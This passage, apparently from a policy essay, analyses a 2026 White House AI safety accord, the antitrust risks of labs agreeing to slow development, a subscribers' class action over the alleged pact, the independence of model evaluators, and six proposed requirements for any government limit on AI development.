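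Breaking the accord carries no penalty. Trump called it "morally binding", and Senator Richard Blumenthal replied that companies could simply choose to stop being morally bound (Krishnan 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*). Penalties alone would not satisfy Levi's condition, because OpenAI would still not learn from the accord whether Meta is doing its share. Each auditor reports to a committee of the audited company's own board, and none of the four layers requires publication. At Meta the committee's independence is also open to doubt, since Zuckerberg controls most of the votes that elect the directors.

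### Who wrote the terms and who was missing

Karpf made the main complaint about the accord two weeks before it, arguing that Amodei wanted the government to require testing and auditing that Anthropic already did, which would cost Anthropic little and its rivals more. China Daily called Amodei's plan a "club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced", according to the Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*.

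The first half of this complaint fits the accord fairly well. Anthropic and OpenAI had both promised to admit outside evaluators before they signed, so the third layer required almost nothing new of them. It is less clear that Anthropic got its way. The accord starts from the belief that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. That is much closer to Zuckerberg's position than to Amodei's, and Zuckerberg and Huang, who had both opposed a slowdown, were able to sign.

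No university, start-up or lab that depends on publishing its model weights signed the accord, although two signatories, Meta and Nvidia, have released open-weight models. Satya Nadella of Microsoft, who had said that pacing should not belong to a handful of entities, attended the White House meeting without signing, as did the heads of AMD and Palantir (Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*).

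The accord binds only the six companies that signed it. They are free to promise more care without anyone's permission, and a start-up that took no part has no new duties. This is a sound defence of the accord for now, but the signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, and the accord suggests that it may make sense to turn its measures into law later. Well before then, banks and insurers might begin asking every AI supplier for a four-layer audit. A start-up with eight directors and no audit department would then face terms written for Google, having had no chance to suggest a cheaper way to meet them. The defence would still hold if the standards meetings admitted outsiders before Congress wrote the results into law.

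### Why a private pact to slow down may be illegal

American law may also forbid companies from agreeing on a limit among themselves. The Sherman Act of 1890 bans contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade, so a plaintiff must first prove an agreement. It need not be written down, but in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) the Supreme Court held that similar behaviour isn't enough if each company might have chosen it independently. A lab that decides independently to slow down doesn't break antitrust law, even if other labs independently do the same.

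If there was an agreement, the court asks what kind. Holland & Knight explains that courts condemn a "naked" agreement between competitors to restrict output, without examining its effects. They judge other collaborations by the rule of reason, which weighs the benefits to competition against the harms. A pact to develop capabilities more slowly could count as a limit on the quality or pace of production. Courts are more likely to apply the rule of reason to a pact to fund safety research together if each lab sets its own timetable.

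Safety is a weak defence if the agreement falls into the first group. The National Society of Professional Engineers forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap engineering led to dangerous buildings. In 1978 the Supreme Court refused to consider this argument, because the Sherman Act is based on the assumption that competition is good, and only Congress can make exceptions. Labs that said racing leads to dangerous models would be making nearly the same argument. They would have a better defence if they showed that their cooperation helps competition, for instance through a common safety test that lets customers compare products. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act guarantees the rule of reason and limits damages to the actual loss for joint research that companies register with the government, but it was not written for agreements to do less research.

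Government involvement protects a pact among developers from antitrust law only in certain forms. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), oil companies that had propped up petrol prices argued that federal officials knew about the scheme. The Court answered that officials' knowledge, or even their tacit approval, gave no immunity. An informal meeting at the White House would therefore not protect a pact. If Congress or an authorised agency imposes the limit, however, the companies are obeying a law rather than making an agreement, and they may lobby for that law together. The Defense Production Act offers a middle route. It lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements among competitors for national defence, which the attorney general and the Federal Trade Commission monitor, and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. The government used this provision for medical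 supplies in 2020. It is unclear whether a court would accept slowing AI development as national defence.

The legal risk is greater for small developers. Successful private plaintiffs collect three times their losses, and any member of a conspiracy can be liable for the whole amount. The Supreme Court held in *Texas Industries v. Radcliff Materials* (1981) that a member who pays can't make the others contribute. If subscribers lost $200 million, the damages would be $600 million. That is less than four days' revenue for a leader with $60 billion in annual revenue, but enough to close a start-up. Plaintiffs usually pursue the richest defendants, but a careful lawyer would still advise a start-up not to join. This is another reason private pacts tend to consist of big companies.

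### The subscribers' lawsuit

Four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies behind them on 18 September 2026, on behalf of a proposed national class of subscribers. They say that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) reduced the value of the subscriptions by agreeing to slow down. They don't object to a company slowing down on its own. The alleged agreement took place largely on 12 September, when Amodei published his first essay and the other three companies' leaders publicly agreed with it. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, adds that the plaintiffs trace the plan back to the employees' July letter.

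Publicly agreeing with an essay is weak evidence of a conspiracy. The leaders named no date, amount or limit, and OpenAI had already paused some training before the essay appeared. The plaintiffs will also have to show that subscribers got less than they would have otherwise, which is difficult while the companies keep releasing better models. Their case would be much stronger if documents showed that the labs had privately agreed on a pace.

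The court has not decided whether anyone broke the law. SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the case and invoke arbitration, which the plaintiffs opposed in October (Koenig (2026), in *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). In the latest ruling, in November, the judge refused to let it separate (Mathur-Ashton (2026), in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*).

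### The request for an exemption

Amodei anticipated this problem in his essay and asked the government to mediate between the labs, or at least to issue a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", which would have let them share information about an escaped model. Sam Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for a waiver to begin, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Senators had already tried earlier in the year to add a narrow exemption to the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). By October companies were asking both Congress and the regulators for a broad exemption covering a coordinated slowdown, which would have let them agree on how fast they would all develop AI (Koenig, 2026, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption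 Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

People in both parties opposed the exemption. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission: "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging." His predecessor, Lina Khan, said existing law could deal with dangerous products. Jonathan Kanter, former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argued that real safety cooperation needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it. Republican Senator Josh Hawley rejected the exemption and any role for companies in writing the rules, and wants to hold companies liable for reckless design instead (MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*).

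Companies might get guidance instead. For now, the Justice Department's position is that any frontier lab with a concern can have a meeting, and it has reportedly considered new guidance on AI safety. The likely model is a 2014 statement on cybersecurity, which told companies that they could share technical information about threats as long as they did not share prices, output or plans. Similar guidance would cover reports of a dangerous model behaviour or a method of containing it, but not release dates or training compute, which are the subject of a pacing agreement.

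In mid-November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reported the views of a panel of antitrust experts, most of whom wanted guidance but no exemption. One pointed to the long history of industries that set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another preferred that the government regulate frontier AI directly. The panel's lack of enthusiasm for a business exemption is notable because the Chamber represents business.

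Antitrust guidance gives developers limited reassurance. The Justice Department revived its programme of advance review letters in July 2026, then in August withdrew a letter it had issued in 1987 (Lent and Schwartz, 2026, *DOJ Revives Business Review Letters, Then Withdraws One*). Even if an agency promises not to sue, subscribers still can. Lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing routes leave more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. That seems right for safety work, but a government that wants the labs to slow down together should order it by law. A law would also cover labs that would refuse to join a pact, and trailing developers could lobby the legislators considering it.

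### How much to leave to officials' judgement

Once a government makes the rule, developers have to trust the officials who apply it. The history of broadcasting licences shows why they might not. In 1972 President Nixon told aides that the Washington Post, which was investigating Watergate, would have trouble renewing its television licences. Challengers, some with ties to Nixon, then contested the licences of two of its Florida stations. The company kept both licences, but it had to mount a long and expensive defence, so it was harmed even though officials never refused a renewal.

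The AI Futures Project favours compute limits over risk estimates because a government can't easily turn them against a company it dislikes. An official could still take a bribe to ignore forbidden training, but an investigator can later compare the logs with the limit. To reduce bias in risk estimates, the Project would average those of several assessors, using the same weights for every company.

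Uniform limits have the drawback of being cruder. The Project's modelling suggests that a constant share cap gains most of its extra time while models are still fairly weak, when that time is least valuable. A cap also treats companies the same whether or not they adopt a safer but less efficient design.

| Rule | What officials have to judge | Room to favour or punish one developer |
|---|---|---|
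| Full pause or absolute cap | How much compute went into research | Little |
| Share cap | Which jobs count as capability research | Some, in borderline cases |
| Wait before a model helps build its successor | Which internal uses are forbidden | Some |
| Capability ceiling | Which tests to use, and whether a developer held its model back on them | Some, mostly when choosing the tests |
| Risk limit | How likely a catastrophe is | A lot |
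| Licence with broad criteria | Whether the developer is fit to proceed | The most |

Even a uniform rule can target a company, because someone chooses the threshold. A legislator who wanted to hurt the invented challenger could apply a share cap only above 200 units of compute and defend that figure as neutral. But legislators do at least set the threshold only once, and in public.

felipecalerof's proposal to raise the cap for companies with an approved safety case combines the two approaches. Officials could not use it to push a company they disliked below the common limit. They could still favour a friend, so they should publish each relaxation with the evidence for it, and give the same allowance to any developer that produces equally good evidence.

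### Whether evaluators are independent

Every rule in the table needs somebody to check compliance, and the candidates have all drawn criticism. Karpf expects embedded evaluators to end up working for the companies they watch. If someone at the next desk does similar work for five times the pay, the evaluator will eventually apply for that job. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books, and notes that supervisors inside banks are backed by law. He also quotes a critic who says that METR, the non-profit that has worked inside Anthropic, has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has.

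METR says it takes no money from AI companies. The American Conservative objects that part of its funding comes from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. This is a reason to want a second evaluator, but a foundation grant gives Anthropic less influence over METR than a fee would. METR's president, Chris Painter, has asked companies and the government to tell the public more about capabilities, safeguards and incidents. An evaluator that served the companies' interests would be unlikely to request this, although making the request is easy. METR's defenders can add that few people know how to test frontier models and most of them have worked together, so a rule against every past tie might exclude everyone qualified to do the job.

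Accenture has fewer social ties to worry about, but Anthropic pays it directly. The best evidence about such payments comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the firms that audited their pollution. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan found that auditors under this system often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was above it. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors by lottery, paid them a fixed fee from a common pool and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and the factories then polluted less.

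The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show which mattered most. Pollution is also easy to remeasure, while two honest experts can disagree about whether a model is safe. The Gujarat method should therefore work well for compute logs and less well for risk estimates. Anthropic's own June framework proposed something similar, but the accord leaves it out.

### Whom the public trusts to decide

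Voters also have to accept these rules, because a legislature can repeal a limit that voters distrust. A Pew Research Center report from April 2025 found that 62% of American adults had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use it responsibly. AI experts were nearly as doubtful, at 53% and 55%. A Gallup survey from the same spring found that 80% wanted rules on AI safety and data security even if that slowed AI development. Asked who should test AI for safety, 72% chose independent experts, far more than chose the government or the companies.

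In 2025 Pew also asked people in 25 countries whom they trusted to regulate AI. In the median country, 53% trusted the European Union, 37% the United States and 27% China. An agreement written by the United States and China alone would start with little trust elsewhere.

All these surveys predate the Hugging Face attack, and most respondents had probably thought little about training limits. Support for "independent experts" may also fall once specific experts are named. Still, the answers give no support to self-regulation, and they suggest that voters would accept a government limit more readily if outsiders checked compliance.

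### What to require of a rule

The evidence above supports six requirements, which a trailing developer can also use to decide whether a proposed limit deserves its cooperation.

1. Trailing developers and the public have seats where the standards are written. In 1980 makers of steel pipe for electrical wiring packed a meeting of the National Fire Protection Association with 230 recruits, who helped to defeat a proposal to approve plastic pipe by 394 votes to 390. The Supreme Court refused to shield them from antitrust liability in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988). The American National Standards Institute now allows no interest group more than a third of the seats on a body that writes safety standards. An AI body could give a third each to leading developers, to other developers and users, and to independent experts and the public.
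2. The authority publishes its reasons, including how it chose the numbers and what it expects each class of developer to lose. It can withhold details that would reveal a training method or help an attacker, but an outside reviewer should see what it withholds.
3. Auditors don't depend on the companies they audit. The authority assigns them, pays them from a common fund and rechecks some of their work, and it publishes at least whether each developer complied.
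4. A developer can appeal to somebody who did not make the decision. The limit should stay in force meanwhile, since nobody can undo a dangerous training run, but a start-up with 18 months of cash needs an answer in weeks. If the authority misses its deadline, it could pay the developer's idle chip costs until it decides.
5. The authority reviews the limit on a fixed date, perhaps every six months at the present rate of progress. A date alone is a weak protection. Congress gave 16 surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001 an expiry date and then made 14 of them permanent. The review should therefore have to compare the actual losses with the forecast ones, and a renewal should need a fresh vote.
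6. The rule states what would end it. OpenAI's suggestion that a ceiling should hold until people can understand and monitor AI behaviour is a start, but it needs a test and somebody to run it. The leader should not be that somebody, because a freeze that preserves its rank gives it a reason to find the safeguards inadequate for another year. A condition that any developer's research could help to satisfy would also give the trailing labs something useful to do while they wait.

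The White House accord meets almost none of these requirements. It has outside auditors, but the companies choose them. That may not matter much for a voluntary promise of good conduct, since any signatory can withdraw. If Congress turns the accord into law, it would have to add the other five requirements and change how companies get their auditors, preferably before the signatories' own standards become what everybody expects.
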